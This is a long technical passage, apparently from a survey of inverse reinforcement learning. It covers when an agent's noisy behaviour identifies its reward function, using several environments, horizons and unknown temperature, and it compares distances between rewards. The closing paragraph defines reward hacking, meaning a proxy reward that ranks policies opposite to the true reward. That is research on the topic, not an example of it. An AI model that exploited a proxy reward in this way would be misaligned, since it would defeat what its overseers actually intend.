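| v = 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0 | −0.12 | −0.61 | −0.69 | −1.59 |
| switching pays 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| staying pays 0 | 0 | −5.62 | 0 | 4.23 |

The third row suggests an agent that likes to stay where it is. The fourth suggests one that hates leaving A and loves leaving B.

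The reward in the first row is the logarithm of the policy. Its value function is zero because the penalties for acting and the bonuses for randomness cancel in every state. Since every state is worth the same, an agent with this reward has no reason to plan. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) calls such rewards myopic. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods set the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward, which tacitly assumes a myopic demonstrator.

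Economists usually pick one reward by fixing the reward of a reference action in each state, as in the last two rows. In John Rust's model of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines, Kang explains, the reference action is replacing the engine, and its payoff is part of the model's specification. If the reference action a₀ has reward zero, the theorem's formula becomes

v(s) = γ Σ P(s'|s,a₀) v(s') − λ log π(a₀|s).

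This is the value equation of an agent that always takes the reference action and receives −λ log π(a₀|s) for it. Since γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution v, which determines every other reward.

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove a more general version. One can fix the average reward in each state under any reference policy, and exactly one fitting reward will have those averages. A reference policy that always takes the same action gives the economists' rule, and a uniform one with averages of zero makes the rewards in each state add up to zero.

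Other recent papers use different rules to choose a reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares criterion weighted by the expert's long-run behaviour, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for a reward that is sparse or has low rank. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows why some such rule is necessary. The objective it optimises has the same value across the whole solution set, so the data provide no basis for choosing one solution over another.

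Kang calls the reference action "a normalization, not a restriction", because every noisy policy fits some reward function that gives that action zero reward. This is right about fitting the behaviour, but the selected reward function is the agent's own only if the agent's reward for the reference action is actually zero. The table shows how much the choice of action can matter.

A reward that depends only on the state cannot fit all noisy behaviour. In the two-state environment, staying in A and switching from B both lead to A, so under such a reward the agent would have to make both choices with the same probability. The agent in the table stays in A 80% of the time and switches from B 50% of the time, so no state-only reward fits it.

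Some questions have the same answer for every reward in the set. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the difference in value between two policies is the same for every fitting reward, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. The fitting rewards differ only by potential shaping, which shifts the value of both policies by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change. Starting from A, always staying is worth 9.52 more than always switching under all four rewards in the table. The fitting rewards also give the same prediction of what the agent would do if someone removed one of its options and nothing else changed.

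### Agents that plan as if they made no mistakes

The entropy bonus makes the agent account for its own future randomness when it plans. A Boltzmann-rational agent is also noisy, but it rates each action as if it would act optimally from the next step on. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−g(s,a)/λ), where g is the shortfall from the previous section. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* covers both kinds of agent in Theorem 3.3. For either kind, two rewards of the form r(s,a) produce the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping.

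The two solution sets thus have the same shape, but they need not be in the same place. A Boltzmann-rational agent's best action has a shortfall of zero, so any other action has a shortfall of λ log(π_max(s)/π(a|s)), where π_max(s) is the probability of the best action in s. The fitting rewards are therefore

r(s,a) = λ log(π(a|s)/π_max(s)) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s').

For the agent in the table, v = 0 gives a reward of −1.39 for switching from A and 0 for everything else. An entropy-regularised agent with this reward would leave A 31% of the time instead of 20%. It leaves more often because both actions in B have the same reward, so it can get a larger bonus for randomness there. An observer who assumes the wrong model of noise will infer a reward from a set that is parallel to the correct one and shares no rewards with it.

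The two models agree when there is only one state, because no action can lead to a better one. Lazzati and Metelli also present a two-action example in which both models give r₁ − r₂ = log(π₁/π₂) at λ = 1.

### States and actions of probability zero

An agent that tries every action eventually visits every state it can reach. Skalse and colleagues show that if the observer sees only the agent's trajectories, the rewards in unreachable states can take any value. Each unreachable state adds k − 1 dimensions to the solution set, because the observer never learns the k − 1 independent action probabilities there. Which states are reachable depends on the starting state and the environment, not on the agent's preferences, so the dimension is still the same for every noisy agent in that environment.

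When states or actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does, any single action can have probability zero, and the solution set has infinitely many dimensions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 paper extends the theorem to such problems over a finite number of steps. The behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes on sets of state-action pairs that the agent encounters with probability zero. These sets are the same for every bounded reward, so here too the ambiguity does not depend on the agent.

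The reward can also be a weighted sum of fixed features, such as speed and distance to the next car. Some changes to the weights may not affect the behaviour, and these changes are the same whatever the starting weights.

### As the noise disappears

With one state and two actions, the theorem reduces to r₁ − r₂ = λ log(π₁/π₂). The rewards that fit a given policy form a line in the plane of pairs (r₁, r₂), parallel to the line of constant rewards. Each policy has its own line, and together the lines fill the plane. This is how often the agent takes the worse action, action 2, for two of the lines:

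| Temperature | r₁ − r₂ = 1 | r₁ − r₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 27% | 12% |
| λ = 0.1 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 485 million |
| λ = 0 | never | never |

At λ = 1, a few hundred choices are enough to tell the two rewards apart. At λ = 0.1, they still lead to different policies, but under either reward an observer would probably see action 1 in all of a thousand choices. At λ = 0, all the lines with r₁ > r₂ give the same policy, so the rewards that fit it form a half-plane.

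The constant rewards on the edge of this half-plane, where r₁ = r₂, fit a deterministic agent only at λ = 0. At any positive temperature, however low, an agent with equal rewards takes each action half of the time. At λ = 0 there is no bonus, so an indifferent agent can take action 1 every time.

The same happens with more states. If the agent visits every state, the dimension of the solution set is:

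| Temperature | Policy uses every action | Policy leaves some actions unused |
|---|---|---|
| λ > 0 | n | no reward fits |
| λ = 0 | n | n + number of unused state-action pairs |

At a positive temperature, an unused action would need a reward of minus infinity. The size of the solution set therefore does change at an exceptional parameter value, λ = 0, but only for policies that leave actions unused. (Cao and colleagues happen to use the same word, writing that the regularised problem "degenerates" to the classical one as λ goes to 0.)

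For a policy that uses every action, λ log π shrinks to zero as λ falls, and the solution set moves towards the space of trivial rewards without changing size. An observer who assumes less noise therefore infers weaker preferences from the same mistakes. For example, if a person in a one-step decision between two options takes the worse one once in a thousand times, the options' rewards must differ by log 999 ≈ 6.9 at λ = 1, by 0.07 at λ = 0.01, and by zero at λ = 0.

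### Other penalties, and rules the agent must obey

The fixed dimension depends on using entropy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show this with two examples, each with one state and rewards of 0 for action 1 and 2 for action 2.

In their Example 4.4, the agent has the entropy bonus with λ = 1, but a safety rule allows it to take action 2 at most 75% of the time. Without the rule it would do so 88% of the time, so its policy is at the limit, (1/4, 3/4). An observer who does not know about the rule will infer that the reward for action 2 is higher by log 3 ≈ 1.10, when it is actually higher by 2. An observer who knows about the rule can conclude only that the difference is at least log 3, because an agent with any stronger preference for action 2 would also take it 75% of the time. The solution set is again a half-plane, even though the temperature is positive.

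Example 4.8 drops the rule and replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities. Like the bonus, this penalty favours an even spread and makes the optimal policy unique. Moving a little probability from action 1 to action 2 raises the reward at a rate of r₂ − r₁ and the penalty at a rate of π₂ − π₁, which is at most 1. If r₂ − r₁ is 2, the agent therefore gains by moving probability until it always takes action 2. The same happens whenever r₂ − r₁ is at least 1, so the solution set is again a half-plane.

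Neither half-plane contains a constant reward, because both agents would choose evenly under one. A solution set can thus have full dimension and still exclude every trivial reward, so the two problems need separate remedies. Trivial rewards no longer fit every agent if each reward has only one optimal policy, which any strictly convex penalty ensures. Keeping the dimension at n also requires that the agent never reach a limit, whether a safety rule or the fact that probabilities cannot be negative.

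Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a sufficient condition for the second kind of limit: the penalty must become infinitely steep as the probability of any action approaches zero. Entropy meets this condition because the bonus for adding probability to an unused action initially grows at an unlimited rate, which outweighs any finite loss of reward. The squared penalty does not, and neither does sparse Tsallis entropy, an alternative from the IRL literature that lets agents give poor actions zero probability.

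## Observing the agent in more than one environment

The previous section listed four rewards that fit an agent who stays in A 80% of the time and chooses evenly in B. They fit only if the agent's discount factor is 0.9. An agent with the same temperature but a discount factor of 0.5 would behave differently under each of them:

| How v was chosen | Stays in A | Switches from B |
|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 80% | 50% |
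| v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0 | 71% | 38% |
| switching pays 0 | 76% | 44% |
| staying pays 0 | 97% | 89% |

Watching a less patient agent with the same reward would therefore tell the four apart, but more data on the first agent could not.

### Two agents with the same reward

Suppose a patient agent has discount factor γ = 0.9, an impatient one has γ' = 0.5, and they share an unknown reward. The formula for a single environment must hold for both of them, with policies π and π' and value functions v and v':

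λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') = λ log π'(a|s) + v'(s) − γ' Σ P(s'|s,a) v'(s').

The reward has dropped out. There is one linear equation for each state-action pair, and the values are the only unknowns. In the environment with states A and B this makes four equations in four unknowns. The two equations for staying express v' in terms of v, and putting the result into the equation for switching from A gives

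(γ − γ')/(1 − γ') × (v(A) − v(B)) = b,

where b is a number the observer can calculate from the two policies. This is ax = b again, with v(A) − v(B) as the unknown. For γ = 0.9 and γ' = 0.5 the coefficient is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the impatient agent stays in A 71% of the time and switches from B 38% of the time, b is about 0.8, so v(A) − v(B) is about 1. That picks out the second row of the table.

If two different rewards each fit both agents, their difference is a trivial reward for each agent. The same equation then holds for the difference with b = 0, so v(A) = v(B). The two rewards can therefore differ only by a constant.

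The equation for switching from B gives v(A) − v(B) a second time, so the observer can check the first answer. If the two answers disagree, no single reward explains both agents, and either they don't want the same thing or they don't choose noisily in the assumed way.

If γ' = γ, the coefficient is zero. Two agents with the same reward then also have the same policy, so b is zero too. This means v(A) − v(B) can take any value, so there is again a second free dimension.

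### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues state the general condition for two environments that may differ in their discount factors, their transition probabilities, or both. They call the pair value-distinguishing if

w(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) w(s') = w'(s) − γ' Σ P'(s'|s,a) w'(s') for all s and a

holds only when at least one of the functions w and w' is constant. Each side of this equation is a trivial reward for one of the environments, so the condition means that no reward except a constant is trivial in both. Their Theorem 2 then follows as in the example: either no reward fits both noisy agents, or the observer can recover it up to a constant.

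*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows how to check this condition for a given pair by computing the rank of a matrix. The matrix has one block of rows for each of the k actions, and the block for action a is I − γPₐ and I − γ'P'ₐ side by side. With n states, the full matrix has nk rows and 2n columns. Two agents determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is 2n − 1. The rank can never be 2n, because constants are trivial everywhere. The test is similar for more agents, and for three the required rank is 3n − 1.

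The rewards that fit both agents form a set of dimension 2n − rank. In the two-state example, the rank is 3 if the discount factors differ, which gives dimension 1, and 2 if they are equal, which gives dimension 2.

If the environments differ only in their discount factor, the test is simpler. One subtracts each action's transition matrix from that of the first action, stacks the differences, and checks that the resulting matrix has rank n − 1. Rolland and colleagues point out that the same condition determines whether one noisy agent reveals a reward that depends only on the state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the condition in terms of shaping, requiring that no non-constant function of the state produce a trivial reward that is the same for all actions. Cao and colleagues show that a second discount factor is always enough for the linear systems with quadratic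 rewards that Kalman studied.

Almost every pair of environments passes the test. The rank falls below 2n − 1 only if certain determinants are all zero. These determinants are polynomials in the transition probabilities and discount factors, and a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. It is therefore enough to find one pair that passes for each n. In one such pair, one action leaves the agent where it is, the others move it around a ring of n states, and the two environments have different discount factors. Rolland and colleagues also drew random transition matrices with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 35, or 2 × 18 − 1, in all 100 draws.

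Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to the mathematical sense of "degenerate", with the pair of environments as the parameters. For nearly all pairs, the solution set has dimension 1, because the only remaining freedom is to add a constant to the reward. For exceptional pairs, some non-constant trivial rewards can be added too, and the dimension is larger, up to n if the two environments have exactly the same trivial rewards. Adding a constant is therefore part of the ordinary case, despite what the name "degenerate solution" suggests. As with a single noisy agent, a constant reward itself fits only if both agents choose uniformly at random.

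### Nearly identical environments

In practice, an observer has to estimate policies from a limited number of choices, so it matters how close a pair is to failing the rank condition. Suppose the impatient agent's discount factor is 0.89 instead of 0.5. The rank is still 3, but the coefficient of v(A) − v(B) falls from 0.8 to 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09. Under the first reward in the table, this agent stays in A 80% of the time and switches from B 50% of the time. Under the second, the figures are 79.8% and 49.7%. An observer would need tens of thousands of choices to tell the two rewards apart, compared with perhaps a few hundred when γ' is 0.5.

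Errors grow accordingly. Suppose the first reward is the true one, and the observer records that the second agent stays in A 81% of the time instead of the correct 80%. The equation for switching from A then gives a value of v(A) − v(B) that is off by about 0.1 if γ' is 0.5, and by 1.8 if γ' is 0.89.

Cao and colleagues note that the stability of their result depends on the ratio between the largest and the second smallest singular values of the system of equations. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, and the smallest is always zero here because of the constants. When the transition probabilities are estimated, random errors will usually make an exceptional pair pass the rank test when it should fail. Rolland and colleagues give a version of the test that guards against this. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the true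 pair passes if the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. With two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is 1.8ε.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a reward learned from two environments can transfer badly when the pair barely satisfies the rank condition. Their expert earns 1 for each step in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 75%, whatever the expert does. In the second, that probability is 25%, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero. Yet the expert's reward with its sign reversed fits the expert's behaviour exactly in the first environment and almost exactly in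 the second, because the expert's actions have little or no effect on the next state. In a third environment, where actions do affect the next state, an agent that optimises the reversed reward falls about 4.81 short of optimal under the expert's reward, which can total at most 10.

They propose to measure the difference between two environments by the principal angles between their spaces of trivial rewards. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to spaces of higher dimension. The first is always zero because both spaces contain the constants. The second is the smallest angle between the spaces after setting aside this shared direction, and it is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. In the two-discount example, the second angle is 15.4° for γ' = 0.5 and 0.32° for γ' = 0.89.

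Their Theorem 3.10 turns the angle θ into a guarantee. If a learned reward makes both experts optimal to within ε̂, then an agent that optimises it in any other environment loses at most

ε̂ / (C sin²(θ/2))

under the true reward, where C depends on the agents' noise and the size of the problem. Between the two angles above, sin²(θ/2) shrinks by a factor of about 2,300. The bound is useful for comparing pairs of environments more than for predicting actual losses. With the usual entropy bonus, 1/C grows exponentially in 1/(1 − γ), and the theorem covers the worst case. The ordering does seem to hold in practice. In a grid world where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, stronger wind increased the angle, and the learned rewards were closer to the truth and worked better under a south wind.

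### What the agent cannot influence

Some kinds of environment fail the rank test no matter how many of them one observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, a part of the state that changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Examples are the weather for a farmer and share prices for a small investor.

If we add any amount to the farmer's reward on rainy days, every policy gains equally, because the farmer can't change how often it rains. The addition is therefore a trivial reward, and it remains one in a wetter or drier climate. If the weather can take m values, the space of trivial rewards still has at least m dimensions after any number of experiments.

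Rolland and colleagues found many more than that in a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state is the firm's capital and productivity, with 20 levels of each, and the firm's decisions don't affect its productivity. For two versions of the model that differ in how much productivity fluctuates, the rank was 552, but identification requires 799. The fitting rewards therefore form a set of dimension 800 − 552 = 248. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and investment), the behavior of the two agents determined the weights exactly, without even a free constant, because no weighted sum of the three is constant.

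Whether a large solution set is exceptional depends on the family of environments considered. Pairs of transition laws that share an exogenous variable have measure zero among all pairs. But a researcher who studies farms or firms encounters only such pairs, so in that research the solution set ordinarily has the larger dimension.

### Agents with a deadline

So far the agents have had no final step. If an agent has only T decisions to make, its policy changes as the end approaches, so observing it in one environment can narrow down its reward function in the way that observing it in several would.

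This does not help if the reward may also change over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* restates the single-environment formula for this case. Any choice of value function at each step before the end gives exactly one time-varying reward that fits, so there are nT free dimensions.

If the reward stays the same, the observer can compare early decisions with late ones. In the two-state environment with T = 2 and no reward after the end, the agent considers only immediate rewards at the last decision, so its choices reveal how much better staying is than switching in each state. At the first decision, in A, it also considers where it will be next. The difference between its two policies in A reveals v(A) − v(B), where v is the value of having one decision left. Together with the choices at the last decision, this determines the reward up to a constant.

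Kuno Kim, Shivam Garg and colleagues analysed such problems for deterministic environments in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random transitions and to a known reward at the end. They use two conditions:

- Full access: an agent that acts at random could be in any of the n states at its last decision.
- Full action-rank: for each possible sequence of actions, list the expected discounted time in each state. Among these lists, n must be linearly independent.

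Their Theorem 4 shows that if there is full access and full action-rank, a noisy agent's policy determines a reward that doesn't change over time, up to a constant. With full access but not full action-rank, more rewards are consistent with the policy. Theorem 3 shows that the reward can't be identified unless there is full access at the given horizon or a later one.

In a deterministic environment, it is enough that the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, and that T is at least d + 1. In the example, that gives T = 2. If the agent cannot stay in its starting state but can return to it by two loops whose lengths have no common factor, T must be at least d plus the product of the lengths. With loops of two and three steps and d = 1, seven decisions are enough.

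Observing an agent in a periodic environment does not identify its reward function, whatever the horizon. For example, if a worker alternates between day and night shifts regardless of what they do at work, adding c to every day-shift reward and subtracting c/γ from every night-shift reward changes none of their decisions, because the shift is in effect an exogenous variable.

### Agents who make no mistakes

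For exactly optimal agents, each new environment adds inequalities instead of equations. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can design the environments needs surprisingly few of them. Their procedure has two phases and is for rewards that depend only on the state.

The experimenter first pairs the states and lets the agent choose, within each pair, between staying and moving to the other state. The agent ends up in the better state of each pair, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. Repeating this with the remaining candidates identifies the best of n states in about log₂ n environments, and finding the worst takes about as many again. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α separately for each state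 until the agent's choice flips. At that point, the state is worth 1 − α on a scale where the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1.

Learning the reward to an accuracy of 0.01 in a problem with 100 states takes about 21 environments. This number grows only with the logarithm of n/ε, where n is the number of states and ε is the accuracy. The result does not determine the reward's unit or zero point.

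After finitely many experiments, the solution set normally still has all n dimensions, but it narrows to a thin wedge around the half-plane of rewards αR + c, where R is the true reward, α ≥ 0 and c is any constant. The constant rewards (α = 0) form the edge of this half-plane, and no experiment can rule them out. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant. They argue that no algorithm could meet a stronger requirement, because an agent with a constant reward is indifferent between all actions and may happen to behave exactly like an agent with some other reward. An algorithm that always identified the indifferent agent correctly would then be wrong about the other agent.

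Few experimenters have such control, so Amin and Singh also studied an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One state had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Even the best of many attempts to infer these rewards from a single maze was off by more than 5 in at least one state. A second maze can show whether the agent passes through a state because that state is rewarding or because it is on the way to one that is.

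### Using the reward somewhere new

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) proved how much an observer must know about a reward to predict behaviour in a new environment. Their Theorem 4.12 concerns agents whose noise gives every action positive probability. The rewards that fit such an agent all lead to the same behaviour under every slightly different transition law, and under any safety constraints, if and only if each differs from the true reward only by a constant. The proof finds two transition laws, arbitrarily close to the original, for which only rewards of this kind lead to the same behaviour as the true reward under both. If the reward can be any function of state and action, observing the agent in one environment with at least two states is therefore never enough.

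This is a demanding standard, because it covers every nearby environment and requires perfect agreement. Rolland and colleagues consider one particular new environment instead. Observing two agents is enough to predict behaviour there if and only if every reward that is trivial in both observed environments is also trivial in the new one. In the investment model, this condition held for a third version with much larger fluctuations in productivity, despite the 248 undetermined dimensions. In a grid world with exogenous wind, observing agents under four different wind patterns was enough to predict behaviour under any other pattern. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper relaxes the requirement of perfect agreement. If a small loss is acceptable, a reward learned in one environment also works in any other environment whose largest principal angle to the first is small.

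The number of environments thus matters less than which ones they are. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two grid worlds that have the same features but different layouts. Teaching a reward in the first leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the second, but a reward taught in the second works in both.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. The method first goes through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. Then it repeatedly picks the environment in which the expert's behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The resulting loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations,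 up to logarithmic factors. In environments outside the available set, there may also be a fixed loss that more demonstrations do not reduce, because it comes from directions of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

The tests used sets of ten random environments that differed from one another to varying degrees. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss over 1,000 new environments was 0.126 for a version that skips the first phase, 0.136 for the full method, 0.196 for taking the environments in turn and 0.244 for using a single one. Copying the expert's behaviour gave a loss of 0.200, so a poor choice of environments can cancel out the advantage of learning a reward. When the ten environments all differed by about the same amount, choosing carefully had little effect (0.029 against 0.032).

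In another test, with 100 mazes, the method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An agent in such a maze wanders at random. If the agent is noisy, this wandering shows that the reward is the same everywhere the agent can reach.

Similar rank conditions apply to games, where each player's situation depends on what the others do. According to *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), an observer can recover a player's exact reward if and only if a certain matrix of features has full rank, meaning as many independent columns as unknowns. Otherwise, the paper's goal is only to find a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true one.

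## Unknown scale and the classes of equivalent rewards

So far, observers of noisy agents have known the temperature λ. Without it, they cannot learn the scale of the rewards and can at best learn how the agent's reward ranks its possible policies. When rewards are grouped by that ranking, the trivial ones are an exception in a precise mathematical sense.

### Rewards that rank policies alike

A reward ranks policies by their expected discounted total, given where the agent starts. Call two rewards equivalent if they rank all policies, including randomised ones, in the same order. Two kinds of change clearly preserve the ranking. One is multiplying the reward by a positive number c, and the other is adding a trivial reward u, which shifts every policy's total by the same amount. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proves that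 for rewards r(s,a) no others do, provided the agent can reach every state. The class of a non-trivial reward r therefore consists of

all rewards cr + u, with c > 0 and u trivial.

The proof uses the polytope of occupancy measures. A policy's total is a linear function of its occupancy measure, so policies with equal totals lie on parallel slices of the polytope. Two non-trivial rewards that rank policies alike have the same slices in the same order, so the totals under r₁ equal c times the totals under r₂, plus a constant. The reward r₁ − cr₂ therefore gives every policy the same total, so it is trivial.

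The trivial reward u contributes n dimensions to the class and the factor c contributes one, so the class has dimension n + 1. The trivial rewards form a single class, because all policies are equally good under any trivial reward. This class has dimension only n, because multiplying a trivial reward by c gives another trivial reward and so adds no dimension.

This is a case of degeneracy in which the parameter is the ranking and the solution set is the set of rewards that produce it. The solution set has dimension n + 1 for every ranking except the one in which all policies tie, which almost no reward produces. The solution set shrinks at that exceptional ranking, whereas in ax = b it could grow from a point to a line at an exceptional value.

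As c goes to zero, cr + u approaches u for any r. Every trivial reward therefore lies on the boundary of every other class, so these classes meet at the trivial rewards like the pages of a book at its spine.

In the environment with states A and B, adding a suitable trivial reward to any reward makes the reward for staying 0 in both states. This leaves two numbers, the rewards for switching from A and from B, which define an arrow in the plane. The arrow's direction gives the class and its length gives the scale. A trivial reward becomes an arrow of length zero, which has no direction. Skalse describes the classes in general as a sphere together with its centre, and in this example the sphere is a circle.

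Equivalence is a strict condition because it covers randomised policies. With one state and three actions, the rewards (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0) put the actions in the same order but are not equivalent. Always taking action 2 ties with tossing a coin between actions 1 and 3 under the first reward, but the coin toss is better under the second.

Knowing which policies are optimal is usually not enough to determine the class. In an earlier article with the same title as the thesis, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that in any environment with more than one state or more than two actions, some rewards have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently. For particular rewards, however, the optimal policies are enough. For example, if actions 1 and 2 out of three are both optimal and action 3 is not, the reward must be equal for actions 1 and 2 and lower for action 3, and all such rewards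 are equivalent.

### An agent of unknown temperature

If the observer knows λ, the rewards that fit an entropy-regularised agent's policy π are λ log π plus any trivial reward. If λ could be any positive number, the solution set is the union of these sets over all λ, which is exactly the equivalence class of log π. The observer can then learn from the agent's behaviour only how its reward ranks policies.

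The solution set has dimension n + 1 unless the policy is uniform. For a uniform policy, log π is constant, so every λ gives the same set, the n-dimensional space of trivial rewards. This happens for no other policy, because trivial rewards fit only uniform behaviour.

Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, and takes action 1 with probability 0.8. Then r₁ − r₂ = λ log 4, which is 1.39 at λ = 1 and 13.9 at λ = 10. Any reward with r₁ > r₂ fits for some λ, so the solution set is a half-plane. The solution set is the same if the probability is 0.51. If it is 0.5, the difference is λ log 1 = 0 for every λ, and the solution set is the line of constant rewards.

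With more than two actions, the frequencies also determine the relative sizes of the preferences. For the earlier agent that takes three actions 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, the difference in reward between the first and second actions is 51% of the difference between the first and third at any temperature.

In practice, an observer cannot easily tell whether they are looking at the exception, because the difference between 51% and 50% exceeds two standard errors only after about 10,000 choices. With fewer choices, the sample may well favour the wrong action, and the observer then infers the opposite half-plane.

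If the observer also allows λ = 0, all the trivial rewards fit again. For a non-uniform policy, these rewards form the edge of the solution set, so adding them leaves its dimension at n + 1.

An observer who learns only the ranking can still get it wrong by assuming the wrong kind of noise. If the earlier agent, which stays in A 80% of the time and chooses evenly in B, is entropy-regularised, its reward points in the direction (−5.62, 4.23). If it is Boltzmann-rational, and so plans as if it will make no mistakes later, the direction is (−1.39, 0). An agent in B gains by moving to A and staying there under the first reward, but not under the second.

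### Measuring the distance between rewards

Researchers who test a reward-learning method need to measure how far the learned reward is from the true one. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, measures this poorly. It can be large between equivalent rewards, such as r and 1,000r, and small between rewards that rank policies in opposite orders, such as 0.001r and −0.001r.

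The second problem arises near trivial rewards. If u is trivial and r is any reward, then u + εr ranks policies exactly as r does for every ε > 0. An arbitrarily small change to a trivial reward can therefore produce any ranking that a reward can produce. The table shows this for one state with three actions and rewards close to (5, 5, 5). Both distances are from the reward in the first row.

| Reward | Actions, best first | Ordinary distance | STARC distance |
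|---|---|---|---|
| (5.002, 5.001, 5) | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 5.002, 5.001) | 2, 3, 1 | 0.0024 | 0.87 |
| (5, 5.001, 5.002) | 3, 2, 1 | 0.0028 | 1 |
| (5, 5, 5) | all tie | 0.0022 | 0.5 |
| (20, 10, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | 16.6 | 0 |

By contrast, the reward (5, 3, 1) keeps its order of actions as long as no entry changes by 1 or more.

The last column uses one of the distances that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, introduced. The name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. To compute such a distance, one first removes potential shaping from both rewards, then divides each by its size, and finally measures how far apart the results are. One way to do the first step is to choose a reference policy with value function V and replace r(s,a) by

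r(s,a) − V(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s').

If the reference policy always stays put, this gives the version of the reward in which staying pays 0.

The first step turns a trivial reward into zero everywhere, so the second step would divide zero by zero. The definition therefore has a separate rule that leaves such a reward at zero. In the version used in the table, every non-trivial reward is then at distance 0.5 from every trivial one and at distance 1 from its own negative. Skalse and Abate mention another version that measures the angle between rewards, where a trivial reward is by convention at a right angle to every non-trivial one.

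The exact distance between a trivial reward and a non-trivial one is a matter of choice, but it cannot be zero. Skalse and colleagues require a distance to limit the loss under the true reward when an agent switches to a policy that the learned reward ranks at least as high. This loss can be at most a constant times the distance times the gap between the best and worst policies. A trivial learned reward ranks all policies equally, so the agent could switch from the best policy to the worst and lose the whole gap. Its distance from any non-trivial reward must therefore be at least some fixed positive number. The paper also requires a matching lower limit on the worst loss. If both rewards are trivial, the gap is zero and both requirements hold for any distance, so the definition must state separately that the distance is 0.

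These distances also jump at trivial rewards. The distance between r and cr is 0 for every positive c but 0.5 at c = 0. Any distance that is zero exactly when two rewards are equivalent must jump there, because r and the zero reward rank policies differently.

Two earlier distances also handle trivial rewards poorly. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes shaping and then uses the correlation between the two rewards, which is undefined if either has become constant. EPIC's limit on the loss is proportional to the size of the true reward's entries. For a nearly trivial reward such as (1000.002, 1000.001, 1000), the entries are large and the gap between the best and worst policies is tiny, so the limit is almost uninformative. DARD, which Wulfe and colleagues proposed in 2022, takes the environment into account but can still depend on transitions that never happen. The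 STARC paper gives an example with three states in a ring, where both rewards are zero on every possible transition. Both are therefore trivial, but DARD assigns them a positive distance.

STARC distances also did better in an experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between the distance and the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimates in large environments are less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still put the tested rewards in the expected order.

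Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a STARC distance to study observers who assume a slightly wrong model of behaviour. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, if a noisy agent takes the first of two actions 50.1% of the time and the observer's model is just wrong enough to make this look like 49.9%, the inferred reward is as far as possible from the true one.

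### When a proxy cannot mislead

A weaker requirement than full equivalence is that the learned reward, or proxy, should never favour a change that makes things worse under the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank any two policies in the set in strictly opposite orders. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable, even if one treats two policies as equal while the other prefers one of them.

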